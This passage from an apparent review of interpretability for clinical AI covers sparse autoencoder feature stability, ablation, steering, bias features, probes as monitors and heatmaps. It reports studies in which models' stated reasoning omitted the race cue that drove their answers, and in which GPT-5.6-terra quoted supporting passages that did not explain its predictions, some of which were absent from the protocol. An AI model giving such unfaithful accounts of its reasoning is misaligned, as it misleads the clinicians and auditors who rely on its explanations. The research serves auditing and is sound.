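The white cell count raises another question, since patients with high troponin may often have high white cell counts anyway. Antal, Csutora and colleagues (2026) devised a check for this in *TRAIL-UKB*. They trained SAEs on a small model of the diagnosis histories of 502,383 people in the UK Biobank, and compared each feature's context with the usual context of the diagnoses that activate it. One feature fired almost entirely on acid reflux. Gastritis or duodenitis appeared elsewhere in the patient's history for 99.6% of its total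 activation, compared with the 31.2% expected from the usual rate among reflux diagnoses, so the feature does separate one group of reflux patients from the rest. Without the same comparison for feature 2187, the white-cell part of its description may add nothing to the troponin part.

Sainsbury and colleagues then retrained the SAE from different random starting weights, or seeds, leaving FlatASCEND unchanged. They paired the features of different runs one to one and counted a pair as the same feature if the cosine similarity of their directions exceeded 0.7, which means the directions were within about 45 degrees of each other. Only 21% of layer-6 features matched across all three runs, compared with 42% at the input layer, where many features detect a single code. The researchers describe individual features as illustrative, not stable. They measured these rates on INSPECT, so the chance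 that feature 2187 would return on MIMIC-IV is unknown.

They suggest the rate is low because the model is small. But in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that smaller language models tended to share more features between runs.

### What the features leave out

The researchers also trained simple classifiers to predict death from the features, the layer's raw activations, and a plain count of the codes in the record. The table gives each classifier's AUROC.

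| Data and period observed | Features | Raw activations | Code counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV, first 48 hours | 0.836 | 0.914 | 0.864 |
| eICU, first 48 hours | 0.871 | 0.880 | 0.827 |
| INSPECT, first year | 0.697 | 0.800 | 0.785 |
| MIMIC-IV, whole stay | 0.997 | 0.975 | 0.945 |

On MIMIC-IV at 48 hours, the features did worse than a method that needs no neural network. They lost almost no performance on eICU, a collection of intensive care stays from 208 hospitals. The figures in the INSPECT row are rough because they are based on only 41 deaths.

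The last row reverses the ranking, but the end of a hospital stay includes events that reveal the outcome, such as orders for comfort care. A manufacturer that quoted only whole-stay results could truthfully report that its features outperform the raw activations, but a reviewer would not learn how well the features predict the outcome when prediction matters.

The loss probably comes in part from the TopK rule, which keeps a few large activations and discards many small ones. On whole INSPECT records, the features explained 13% of the variation in length of stay, compared with 67% for the raw activations. The researchers suggest that large activations mark discrete events, while quantities depend on the small ones. In an audit, a list of a patient's active features can therefore omit information that the model uses for its score, even when every label is right.

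### The warfarin test

Warfarin slows clotting and so raises the INR, a blood test of clotting time. FlatASCEND reproduces this association in the records it generates. Sainsbury and colleagues also tried to find out whether the features that respond to high INR results are responsible for the association. They generated records for 200 patients, compared INR with and without warfarin, then removed those features and repeated the comparison.

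Ablating a feature is harder than ablating a unit. The obvious method is to set the feature to zero in z, decode, and put the result in place of h. But this also replaces everything else in h with the SAE's imperfect copy. Suppose one number in h is 10, the SAE rebuilds it as 9, and the feature contributes 2 of that. The obvious method leaves 7, a drop of 3, although the feature accounts for only 2. The researchers instead added the difference between two reconstructions to the original:

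h′ = h + (ĥ without the feature − ĥ)

In the example, this gives 10 + (7 − 9) = 8, the right answer. Both reconstructions contain the same error, so it cancels. If the analyst removes nothing, h stays exactly as it was. The change cut the noise in the experiment about 86-fold.

As with units, the result needs a random control, in this case removing the same number of features chosen at random. This control shows how much change to expect from disturbing the layer and from chance variation in the generated records alone. The table gives the change in the warfarin association. A negative number means the association weakened, as it should if the INR features carry it.

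| Layer and method | INR features removed | Random sets, average | Random sets, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, full reconstruction | +0.034 | +0.011 | −0.09 to +0.09 |
| 6, difference only | −0.010 | +0.037 | −0.01 to +0.04 |
| 9, difference only | −0.039 | −0.022 | −0.06 to +0.01 |
| 9, difference only, amplified | −0.140 | −0.055 | −0.14 to +0.02 |

No result fell outside the random range, although two were at its edge. In the first row, the association even became stronger. Quoting only the last row, where the INR features had 2.5 times the average random effect, would give a much more favorable impression than the full table.

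The researchers blame imperfect reconstruction and the small number of random sets, between 10 and 20 per test. With ten sets, a result more extreme than all of them would still occur by chance about one time in eleven. The INR information might also remain in features they did not remove, or in the part of h that the SAE fails to rebuild. The test therefore does not show that the INR features are irrelevant, but it does mean that nobody could cite them as the cause of the warfarin association. A stricter version would use hundreds of random sets and match them to the INR features on how often they fire, because removing rarely active features tends to have little effect.

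### Medical images and pathology

Results from scans look better. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on two image models, BiomedParse and the general-purpose DINOv3, using 909,873 CT and MRI slices. They held out all scans from three of the ten institutions for testing. Simple anatomy classifiers using only ten SAE features reached 87.8% of the AUROC obtained with the full activations for BiomedParse, and 82.4% for DINOv3.

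The percentages overstate how much the features recover, because random guessing already gives an AUROC of 0.5. That is 55% of the 0.907 that BiomedParse's full activations scored. Ten features reached about 0.80, which is 73% of the distance between guessing and the full score. For DINOv3, the same calculation gives 61%. Wesp and colleagues included a good control, an untrained copy of BiomedParse with random weights. SAEs rebuilt its activations with an explained variance of up to 0.915, close to the 0.941 they reached on the trained model, but classifiers using those features scored at most 0.651. The useful information therefore came from what BiomedParse had learned. The control also shows that low reconstruction error is not evidence that the features are meaningful.

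A language model, MedGemma, labeled each feature from five images that strongly activated it. In a separate call, it received the same images and had to pick the right description from five. It picked correctly for 83 of 100 DINOv3 features and 70 of 100 BiomedParse features, compared with 20 expected from guessing. These were the 100 features in each model that scored highest for responding to one kind of anatomy. The four wrong descriptions came from other features, so MedGemma could often find the right one just by telling an abdominal CT from a brain MRI. Like the check of unit 212's top 20 images, this test measures only a kind of precision.

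The dataset covers normal anatomy, so the study does not show whether a feature can separate consolidation from a tumour. Wesp and colleagues did not retrain the SAEs to see whether the same features returned, or remove features to measure the effect on a clinical prediction. Holding out three institutions is a strength, but it shows only that features for organs and scan types carry over to new hospitals, where anatomy is much the same.

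Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSE*, tested SAE features against changes in equipment, using prostate tissue samples to predict whether cancer would return within five years. They first trained a classifier to use 3,840 SAE features to tell two scanners apart. They then set the features most indicative of the second scanner to zero and trained the relapse model on the rest. On those two scanners, average AUROC was 0.684 with the raw activations, 0.693 with all the features and 0.696 with 256 of them set to zero. Most of this small gain therefore came from using the SAE rather than from removing scanner information.

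On four sets of slides with unfamiliar preparation or scanning, masking 256 features gave an AUROC of 0.610, slightly below the 0.614 for the raw activations. Masking 3,500 raised it to 0.622, though performance on thinly cut tissue fell. That left only 340 features, so the gain is hard to attribute to a few identifiable scanner features. All the samples came from one hospital's collection, so the results cover differences in equipment and preparation but not differences between centres. Witte and colleagues repeated their experiments with five seeds and found similar performance, but they did not check whether performance depended on the same features each time.

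### Whether the same features return

Several groups have run that check on other networks. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of the language model GPT-2. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three SAEs at each of several settings on Pythia-70m, a small language model. Antal and colleagues also refitted their SAEs on UK Biobank data twice.

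| Study | Network | Test of stability | Features that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sainsbury and colleagues | Health records, layer 6 | Match across all 3 runs | 21% |
| Antal and colleagues | Diagnosis histories | Match in all 3 runs | 37% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, K = 64 | Match in at least 95% of other runs | 52% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70m, K = 64 | Match in all 3 runs | 64% |
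| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70m, K = 256 | Match in all 3 runs | 3% |

The rows are not strictly comparable because Antal and colleagues counted only features with at least 100 activations, and matched them by when and in what context they fired as well as by direction. But the last two rows can be compared with each other, since they differ only in K. Gerasimov and colleagues saw the same trend on GPT-2, where raising K from 32 to 80 improved reconstruction and lowered the share of stable features from 62% to 50%. A manufacturer can therefore reduce reconstruction error while making its features less reproducible, so a file should report both reconstruction error and feature stability.

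Longer training makes features more stable. Among the features that Lim and colleagues could classify as clearly stable or unstable, 15% were stable after 50 million tokens and 76% after a billion. Short training may explain the 21% in the health-record study better than model size does, though nobody has tested this there. Even after 10 billion tokens, about 8% of the features in the GPT-2 study reappeared in almost none of the other runs.

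Three runs also give little evidence about any one feature. A feature that returns in half of all runs will match in both of the other runs one time in four. With ten extra runs, it would match in all of them about one time in a thousand. Lim and colleagues offer a screen that uses six measurements from a single run to predict which features will return. Its AUROC was 0.87 on Pythia-70m but fell to 0.41, worse than guessing, when they applied it to GPT-2 without rescaling the measurements. Rescaling raised it to 0.77. The screen can help a manufacturer choose which features to test, but it can't replace retraining.

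The usual matching rule compares only decoder directions, which determine what a feature adds to the layer. The encoder determines when the feature fires, which is what a label describes. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) therefore also reports a stricter measure that counts two features as shared only if both their encoders and decoders match. The stricter measure is the better test for a claim such as "feature 1840 detects consolidation".

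A stable feature may still have no clinical meaning. One feature that Antal and colleagues found in all three runs fired mainly on self-reported illnesses dated 1 July, apparently the date the database fills in when the real one is missing. Moving these events to 15 June stopped the feature from firing at all. The feature reproducibly reflects how the records were kept, so a model that relied on it would be using a shortcut.

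### High scores for random features

Other common measures of quality are easier to pass than stability. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models whose weights were random, so the models had learned nothing. The automatic labels for these features could still score surprisingly close to those for features from trained models, possibly because text already has structure, which a random network passes on. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-2 and found that label scores could again be high, but a far smaller share of the features remained stable when the SAE was retrained.

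In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the SAE instead of the model. In one version, training could move each feature's direction only slightly from its random starting point. These restricted SAEs scored about the same as ordinary ones on label quality (0.87 against 0.90) and on targeted edits to the model's output (0.73 against 0.72). So a high score on either measure is weak evidence that training has found the network's own concepts.

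Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known features, some common and others very rare. Four types of SAE all reached an explained variance of 0.71, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were common ones. If clinical networks behave similarly, an SAE is most likely to miss the rare diseases and small subgroups that an auditor most needs to examine, and missing them will hardly change its overall reconstruction error.

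Learned features beat random ones in at least one clinical setting. *ECG-InterpBench* (Duan, 2026) compared six models that read electrocardiograms. For 49 measurements, such as heart rate, the best single SAE feature correlated with the measurement more strongly than the best of an equal number of random directions, by 0.034 to 0.088 on average. The advantage is real but modest, and a reviewer would not see how modest without the random comparison.

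### Changes that features barely register

An SAE can also keep a concept but lose part of the distinction that matters clinically. Balogh (2026), in *A Symmetry-Matching Approach to Blind-Spot Reduction in Sparse Autoencoders*, took pairs of sentences that differed in one respect, such as a negation or a number, and measured how much the SAE's features changed. For some pairs, they hardly changed. In the language model Qwen 2.5, the features lost some of the information about negation that was present in the raw activations. A probe separating negated from ordinary sentences had an AUROC of 1.00 on the raw activations but 0.85 on the features.

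Balogh added a loss term that penalises uneven responses to such changes, which raised the figure to 0.91. On pairs from real chest X-ray reports that differed in negation, side, severity or anatomical direction, the weakest responses grew only slightly. A separate test on left and right showed no clear benefit in two models and a small decline in a third. If a manufacturer claims that a feature represents chest pain, the reviewer should therefore ask for its activation on both "chest pain" and "denies chest pain", and for the same comparison on the raw activations. The fault lies in the SAE if only the features fail to separate the two phrases, and in the model if the raw activations fail too.

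### Stable groups of unstable features

Defenders of SAEs can reply that matching features one by one is too strict. Several features may together cover a region of the layer's possible states, and two SAEs can divide that region differently, just as two grids at different angles can cover the same map. No single feature would then match, even though both SAEs had found the same structure.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the region covered by one run's unstable features also accounted well for the unstable features of other runs. Duan found a similar pattern using 100,000 electrocardiograms from MIMIC-IV. Across the six models, the average similarity between matched features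 was only 0.29 to 0.38, but the regions covered by the most active features overlapped by 0.70 to 0.78. Some of this overlap would be expected even between unrelated features, since up to 256 features can span a third of a layer with 768 dimensions.

The reply is persuasive about what an SAE finds in the layer as a whole, but it is less useful to a manufacturer that wants to cite feature 1840. A region covered by 40 features has no obvious one-word label, and even if the region is stable, the label of any one feature in it may not be. The unstable features in GPT-2 also had little influence on the model's predictions and often responded to fragments of words. A manufacturer could instead claim something about the group, for example that the 40 features together carry information about consolidation. It would have to show that the group covers the same region after retraining, and that removing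 the group lowers the pneumonia score more than removing random groups does.

Another option is to keep only the features that recur across training runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new SAE from those most likely to recur. After brief further training, it reconstructed the layer's activations about as well as an ordinary SAE.

If a manufacturer saves one SAE and never retrains it, each feature is a fixed direction, and a reviewer can test its label and effect like those of any other direction. Those tests can support a claim about that direction in that version of the product. To claim that the network itself "represents" consolidation with feature 1840, the manufacturer should also report how many times it retrained the SAE and how often the feature came back, since another run of the same procedure might have divided the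 layer differently and produced another list of concepts.

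## Using internal features to find and correct a model's faults

A feature can reveal a fault even if it does not reappear when researchers retrain the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Suppose an analyst notices that a feature labelled "portable X-ray" raises the pneumonia score. If portable images of clear lungs also score higher than standing ones, the model is using the type of X-ray as a shortcut, whether or not the feature is stable. Correcting the fault by editing the feature is harder, because the edit has to remove the shortcut without harming anything else the model does. Researchers have now tried both finding and correcting faults this way in models that read clinical text.

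### Removing formatting cues from a mortality model

Hospital notes contain line breaks, section headings and placeholders for removed names, none of which describe the patient's health. A model may still use them to predict outcomes if, for example, staff use a different template for sicker patients. Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, used their method, CAST, to try to remove such cues from models that predict death within 30 days of discharge after a stay in intensive care. Their dataset contained 49,832 discharge notes, about 1,830 of them for patients who died in that period.

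Mu and Chen trained sparse autoencoders on two clinical language models, ClinicalBERT and Clinical-Longformer. They used a general-purpose language model to name each feature from the ten passages that most activated it and to classify whether it was a formatting artefact. They ran this step three times and removed a feature only if all three runs classified it as an artefact unrelated to mortality. This left in place about half of the features that at least one run had classified as artefacts. They subtracted the removed features' contributions from the activations of the layer each autoencoder was trained on, then retrained the later layers on what remained.

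To show which features the retrained model relied on, they gave each feature j a score for each note x:

Aⱼ(x) = Σₜ zₜⱼ ⟨∇ₜs, dⱼ⟩

Here zₜⱼ is the feature's activation at token t, dⱼ is its direction, and ∇ₜs measures how the logit s responds to small changes in the layer's activations at that token. The term in angle brackets is the logit's response along the feature's direction. If a feature has activations of 2 and 1 at two tokens, and the logit rises by 0.1 and 0.05 per unit of activation there, its score is 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25. Removing the feature should therefore lower the logit by about 0.25.

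The score is an estimate because it assumes that the logit changes in a straight line as the feature shrinks to zero. It is faster to compute than exact ablation, which needs a separate run for every feature, because one forward and one backward pass score all the features. On 30 notes, Mu and Chen compared the scores with exact ablation for about 180 features per note and found an average rank correlation of 0.976. The sizes agreed less well, with an average relative error of 38%. The scores are good for deciding which features to examine first, but a manufacturer that quotes the size of an effect should measure it by exact ablation. The comparison left out notes with a predicted risk below 5% or above 95%, and it removed features one at a time, so it could not reveal backups.

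The table compares CAST's AUROC with those of ordinary training and a simpler remedy, which is to delete the artefacts from the text before training. Matryoshka and TopK are types of SAE. An asterisk marks a statistically significant gain over ordinary training.

| Model and layer | Ordinary training | Text clean-up | CAST, TopK | CAST, Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT, 11 | 0.832 | 0.855 | 0.858* | 0.838 |
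| ClinicalBERT, 8 | 0.825 | 0.823 | 0.843* | 0.842* |
| Clinical-Longformer, 11 | 0.867 | 0.857 | 0.874* | 0.864 |
| Clinical-Longformer, 8 | 0.856 | 0.837 | 0.852 | 0.853 |

CAST improved AUROC significantly in four of the eight configurations and lowered it slightly in three. In the first row, text clean-up came within 0.003 of the best CAST result, but it did worse than ordinary training in the other three rows. No configuration significantly improved the area under the precision-recall curve, which is more informative than AUROC when an outcome is as rare as these deaths (3.6% of test notes). The significance tests account for chance in which patients were tested but not for chance in training, because Mu and Chen trained each model with only one random seed.

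Predicted risks moved closer to actual outcomes in seven of the eight configurations but were still inaccurate. The best Brier score (the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, so lower is better) was 0.051, which is worse than the score of about 0.035 from giving every patient the same 3.6% risk. Mu and Chen regard CAST as a research tool that is not ready for clinical use.

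A further experiment supports the choice of features. Blocking the artefact features in ClinicalBERT improved performance, while blocking an equal number of mortality-related features reduced it. Blocking a random set of features would have been a useful third comparison.

The ranked list of features is useful to an auditor partly because some entries look wrong. Features for walking independently lowered the predicted risk and a feature for palliative care raised it, as a clinician would expect. But the feature that raised predicted risk most, by 0.21 on average when active, responded to a "soft" abdomen, normally a reassuring finding. Another is listed as "COPD exacerbation" (a flare-up of chronic lung disease), but its example passage is about fever, worsening pain and drainage, and reads more like standard advice on when to call a doctor. A third responded to the heading "major surgical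 or invasive procedure", so it may be a formatting cue that the three-run rule missed.

A clinician could check these entries quickly, but none reviewed the labels in the study. All the notes, including the older collection that Mu and Chen used for a second test, came from one institution. The main reason to remove a hospital's formatting cues is to make the model work better at other hospitals, and this cannot be tested with these data. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, report that penalising reliance on spurious SAE features brought accuracy in the worst-affected group to its ceiling, though this was on a chest X-ray dataset they had deliberately confounded.

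### Features tied to a patient's race

Mu and Chen looked for cues that carry no clinical information. Race is harder to deal with because some conditions are more common in some groups, and the same feature can respond both to a legitimate association and to a stereotype. In *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) studied the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, a general-purpose model. They ran discharge summaries, only 4.3% of which mentioned race, through each model and trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from the SAE features whether the patient was Black or white.

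The most predictive feature in each model fired on terms such as "African-American". It also fired on conditions more common among Black patients, such as gestational hypertension (high blood pressure in pregnancy), and on mentions of incarceration, gunshot wounds and cocaine. The public label for such a feature would not have shown this, because public labels generally come from ordinary text. One feature in the smaller model was labelled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" but fired on heart valve replacements in clinical notes. Ahsan and Wallace therefore relabelled the features using clinical notes, and an auditor should expect the same of a manufacturer that uses someone else's SAE.

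To test whether the feature also affected the models' answers, Ahsan and Wallace used steering, which means changing activations along a chosen direction to change the output. They raised the race feature's activation while the models read 500 summaries and judged whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Steering with a feature for white patients changed that share by −1 and +9 points, respectively. The models' written reasoning never mentioned race as a factor, so a reviewer who relied on it would have missed the cause.

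The size of the increase is weak evidence about ordinary use, because the researchers had used 100 other summaries to choose a steering strength that gave a high share of "yes" answers without much loss of fluency. The experiment shows that the feature can produce a biased answer, but not how often it does so without steering.

They next tried to reduce bias by setting the feature to zero. In a simple task, the models generated a fictional patient with a given condition. The table shows the share of these patients who were Black.

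| Condition | Original model | With an instruction to avoid stereotypes | With the feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Removing the feature worked better than the instruction for all three conditions, but more realistic tasks gave a different result. In these tasks, the models read a patient's notes and either judged the risk of one of the conditions or decided whether to offer pain medication. The researchers gave the models two versions of each case that differed in the patient's stated race (and, in the pain cases, sometimes the name). The answers differed significantly by race in all five combinations of task and model tested. The researchers then removed every feature they had identified as related to race, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger.

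This changed the models' preference for "yes" over "no" by at most 2.9%. For uterine fibroids, the removal reduced the difference between Black and white versions by only 0.05, from 0.51 on the logit scale. For gestational hypertension, the difference fell by 0.03, from 0.18, and in the other three combinations it did not change. Removing features in five layers at once worked no better. Telling the models not to make assumptions based on race reduced the difference in four of the five combinations, but in the cocaine task it overcorrected and produced more "yes" answers for white patients.

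Ahsan and Wallace suggest that information about race may be concentrated in a few features in simple tasks but spread across clinical concepts in realistic ones. If so, removing more of it could also remove information the model needs. For an auditor, the feature was most valuable as a source of ideas for tests, since few people would think to test the model's predictions of belligerence. Changing the patient's race in the text was enough to reveal the bias in the five realistic combinations, and this requires no access to the model's activations.

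### Four attempts to correct missed hazards

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test of correction in *Interpretability without actionability*. They used 400 short cases, 144 of which contained a hazard that needed action, such as a drug interaction or an obstetric emergency. Two language models read each case and advised on what to do. Steerling-8B, which passes information through thousands of named concepts, detected 51 hazards, and the general-purpose model Qwen 2.5 7B detected 65.

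The researchers then tried to correct the missed hazards in four ways. In Steerling, they changed the activations of the 20 concepts most closely associated with each type of hazard. In Qwen, they trained an SAE and held the 20 features most strongly associated with hazards at their average level in detected hazards. The other two methods, which they called activation patching and a "truthfulness separator vector" (TSV), were almost the same. Both added a direction to Qwen's activations, calculated as the average difference between detected and missed hazards, but they did so at neighbouring layers.

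The table shows how many missed hazards each method corrected and how many correct detections it lost. The Steerling figures cover only the cases written by physicians.

| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept steering | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | 26 corrected, 29 lost |
| SAE feature steering | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 corrected, 0 lost |
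| Activation patching, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | None reported |
| Activation patching, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | None reported |
| TSV steering, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 7 corrected, 7 lost |
| TSV steering, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | Not completed |

Concept steering did no better than changing random concepts. The version in the table also set the hazard concepts to zero, which should make hazards harder to detect if the concepts work as labeled. The 17 corrections therefore more likely came from disturbing the model than from using its concepts.

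TSV steering at strength 10 gave the best result, raising the number of detected hazards from 65 to 80. The random-direction control at that strength did not finish within the available computing time. At strength 5, TSV steering produced a net gain of 10 cases, while steering in a random direction produced a net loss of 6, which suggests that the TSV direction carries relevant information. But Basu and colleagues calculated that direction from the same 144 hazards they tested it on, so the gain would probably be smaller on new cases.

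The counts also leave out the 256 harmless cases. A change that made Qwen report a hazard in every case would correct all 79 misses and lose none of the 65 detections. Without the number of new false alarms, a reviewer cannot tell whether steering made the model better at recognising hazards or just more likely to report one whether or not it was present.

The SAE result is weak evidence against SAEs in general. Basu and colleagues trained their SAE on 62,662 tokens, fewer than four for each of its 16,384 features, whereas the CAST study used about 410 million tokens. On average, 1,455 features were active at each token, compared with 64 in CAST, so the autoencoder was hardly sparse. With that many active features, fixing 20 of them may change little.

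No answer changed, which is also surprising because the method replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's imperfect copy. The researchers suggest that later layers compensated. A reviewer should first rule out a programming error by using the same code to make a change known to work. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) included such a check in a study of medical exam questions. The code could steer a model's refusals, so a programming error was a less likely reason that 29 attempts to steer the model towards correct answers produced no reliable gain.

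### How much the model "knew"

Basu and colleagues conclude that Qwen's activations contained the information needed to detect hazards, but its answers often didn't reflect it. A probe trained on the activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982, while Qwen's answers detected 45% of hazards. They call this a 53-percentage-point gap between knowledge and action.

An AUROC covers every threshold, while 45% is the sensitivity at a single threshold, where specificity was 84%. Accuracy allows a fairer comparison because it is available for both the probe (96%) and the answers (70%).

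Some of that gap comes from how the researchers scored the answers. A program counted a hazard as detected only if the answer contained a phrase from a fixed list, such as "call 911" or "call your doctor". But the prompt said that a care coordinator was asking about a patient, so the model often wrote phrases like "contact the patient's healthcare provider", which the list didn't include. Another 37 hazards concerned privacy or patients not taking prescribed medicines, and a sensible answer to these might contain none of the listed phrases. A better parser raised Qwen's measured sensitivity from 45% to 73%.

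*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) also attributes apparent triage failures to how researchers collect answers, specifically to the multiple-choice format. It reports that the activations of three medical SAE features barely changed between formats. Before a manufacturer claims that its model detects a hazard internally but fails to report it, a clinician should read a sample of the model's answers.

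The probe's score is also hard to interpret because the cases came from two sources. Physicians wrote 200 of them for the study, and the other 200 were real messages from patients' records.

| Source | Hazardous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Written by physicians | 132 | 68 |
| Real messages | 12 | 188 |

A classifier that could tell only which source a case came from would have an AUROC of about 0.83 without any medical knowledge. In 67% of random pairs of one hazardous and one harmless case, the hazardous case comes from the physicians and the harmless one from the real messages, so the classifier would rank them correctly. In another 30%, both cases come from the same source and it would have to guess, which gives 0.67 + 0.30/2. Flagging every case written by a physician would give an accuracy of 80%, higher than the 70% for Qwen's answers.

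The probe does better than that, so it must also use other information. But the overall AUROC doesn't show how much of that information concerns hazards and how much distinguishes invented cases from real messages. The probe already reached 0.964 at the first layer examined, before most of the network's processing, which suggests that word choice was enough for most of its performance. Reporting the AUROC separately for each source would remove this problem, although the estimate for real messages would be imprecise because they include only 12 hazards.

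### Probes as warning signals

Since the probe outperformed the steering methods, Basu and colleagues suggest using a probe as an independent monitor that sends doubtful cases to a person. Such a monitor does not have to change the model's behaviour, so it could be useful even if the probe's direction has no effect on the output.

Liu tested a similar idea on questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually answered correctly but sometimes got wrong after a long chain of reasoning. Steering did not correct these errors, and one attempt lowered accuracy by 12.1 percentage points, apparently because the direction associated with the errors overlapped with those the model needed for the task. But a probe of the activations could help decide when to withhold an answer. It distinguished correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.716 on held-out training questions and 0.610 on a separate test set. The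 probe did better than five other measures of uncertainty that also needed only one run of the model, but on the test set it would still rank an incorrect answer above a correct one about four times in ten.

Running the model ten times and taking the most common answer was more effective. Agreement among the runs predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.804, and using the most common answer raised accuracy on the test set by 7.4 points. This method takes ten times as much computing but needs no access to the activations, and it corrects errors as well as detecting them. A manufacturer that proposes a probe as a safeguard should compare it with this method.

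A probe may also add nothing to the text. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) describes probes that flag weakly supported medical claims in 22 models, with a median AUROC of 0.692. The signal depended largely on wording, and a plain text classifier did about as well. Outside medicine, *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) proposes training one classifier on the activations and another on the text, then subtracting the second AUROC from the first. An auditor could request this check. If the difference is close to zero, the manufacturer can use the text classifier, which is easier to inspect and will keep working when the model changes.

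A probe's alarm also has to come early enough to act on. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) reports tests of probes meant to raise an alarm before a language model gets stuck repeating itself. For two models, the alarm usually came before the repetition, but for a third, Mistral, it usually came afterwards. A probe for a clinical model could have an excellent AUROC and still raise the alarm only after the clinician has read the wrong advice. The manufacturer should therefore state when the alarm appears, as well as how many errors the probe catches and how many false alarms it raises at the chosen threshold.

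### Using an open model's features to check a closed one

All these methods require access to the model's activations, which a manufacturer building on a closed commercial model may not have. *SAE-Audit* (Shen, 2026) uses features from an open model instead. The task is to predict a clinical trial's outcome from its protocol, for example whether the trial will finish or stop early.

Shen ran past protocols through the open model Llama-3.1-8B and named the SAE features they activated. To test each name, a second language model used it to try to pick out passages on which the feature was active. Of 11,082 named features, 1,772 passed. Shen then measured how often past trials with each feature had stopped early. For a new protocol, the method lists the features present and their past association with the outcome, and gives this list to the closed model as text.

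On 250 protocols, this raised the balanced accuracy of the closed model GPT-5.6-terra from 62.9% to 70.8%, a gain of 7.9 percentage points (95% interval 1.9 to 14.0). Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so guessing gives 50%. When Shen reversed the direction of every association, GPT-5.6-terra scored 59.8%, so the gain depended on the content of the list, not just on being asked to reconsider. A weaker model, deepseek-v4-flash, gained 10.1 points with the correct list and lost 18.2 with the reversed one. Wrong evidence can therefore lower accuracy more than correct evidence raises it, which is a reason to check feature labels carefully before showing them to a model or a clinician.

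The list describes patterns that Llama's features pick up in past trials. Despite its name, the method does not audit the internals of the closed model, GPT-5.6-terra, which may represent the same protocols quite differently. Shen also notes that the patterns are associations, not causes of a trial's outcome. A manufacturer could use such a list to improve or question an answer, but not to support a claim that the closed model contains a unit or feature for a particular finding.

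Another of Shen's tests does provide evidence about the closed model, using only inputs and outputs. Shen had GPT-5.6-terra quote the passages that supported its prediction, then deleted those passages and asked again. The prediction changed only 1.2 times as much as it did after deleting random passages of similar length. Shen also could not find about 16% of the quotations in the protocol. The model's stated reasons were therefore a poor guide to what its predictions depended on.

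### Why correction needs stronger evidence than detection

An imperfect detector can be useful because someone checks what it finds. If a feature's label leads an auditor to wrongly suspect racial bias, a test with matched patients will show no difference, and the auditor will have lost only a few hours. However, correcting the model imperfectly changes patients' results directly, and people may not notice the new errors.

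False alarms can easily outnumber the errors corrected. Among the real messages in the triage study, Qwen missed 9 of the 12 hazards. If TSV steering corrected 24% of misses, as it did overall, it would find about two more hazards. If it also caused false alarms in just 5% of the 188 harmless messages, that would add about nine. Deciding whether this is worthwhile requires both numbers, as well as knowing how serious the hazards are and how much time staff have.

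An internal edit should therefore meet the same standard as any other new version of the product. The manufacturer should finalize the edit before testing it, then report sensitivity and specificity on new patients, including subgroups that the fault affected and subgroups it did not. The manufacturer should also compare the edit with simpler remedies, such as cleaning the text, changing the instructions or retraining on better data. A simpler remedy that works as well is usually preferable, because its safety does not depend on the manufacturer having labelled a feature correctly.

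## Heatmaps, importance scores and models built to be readable

A reviewer is more likely to find a heatmap in a file than an analysis of hidden units. Most of the 18 devices for which Salih and colleagues found evidence on explainability offered a heatmap or something similar. Models that use health records often come with a list of the input variables that contributed most to a risk score. Both are post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after training. They relate the output to the input without showing what the units in between represent, so they can't confirm that unit 212 detects consolidation. They might still help test the reasoning claim, for example by showing that a pneumonia score depends on the edge of the film instead of the lung.

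### How a heatmap is computed

The simplest heatmap gives each pixel the gradient of the score, ∂s/∂x, which is how fast the score s changes as the pixel x gets brighter. A large gradient means that the score is sensitive to the pixel, but not necessarily that the pixel produced the score. Conversely, if a white patch has already pushed the score to its ceiling, making the patch slightly brighter barely changes the score, so the gradient there is close to zero. Integrated gradients reduces this problem by adding up the gradients over a series of images from a blank one to the patient's own.

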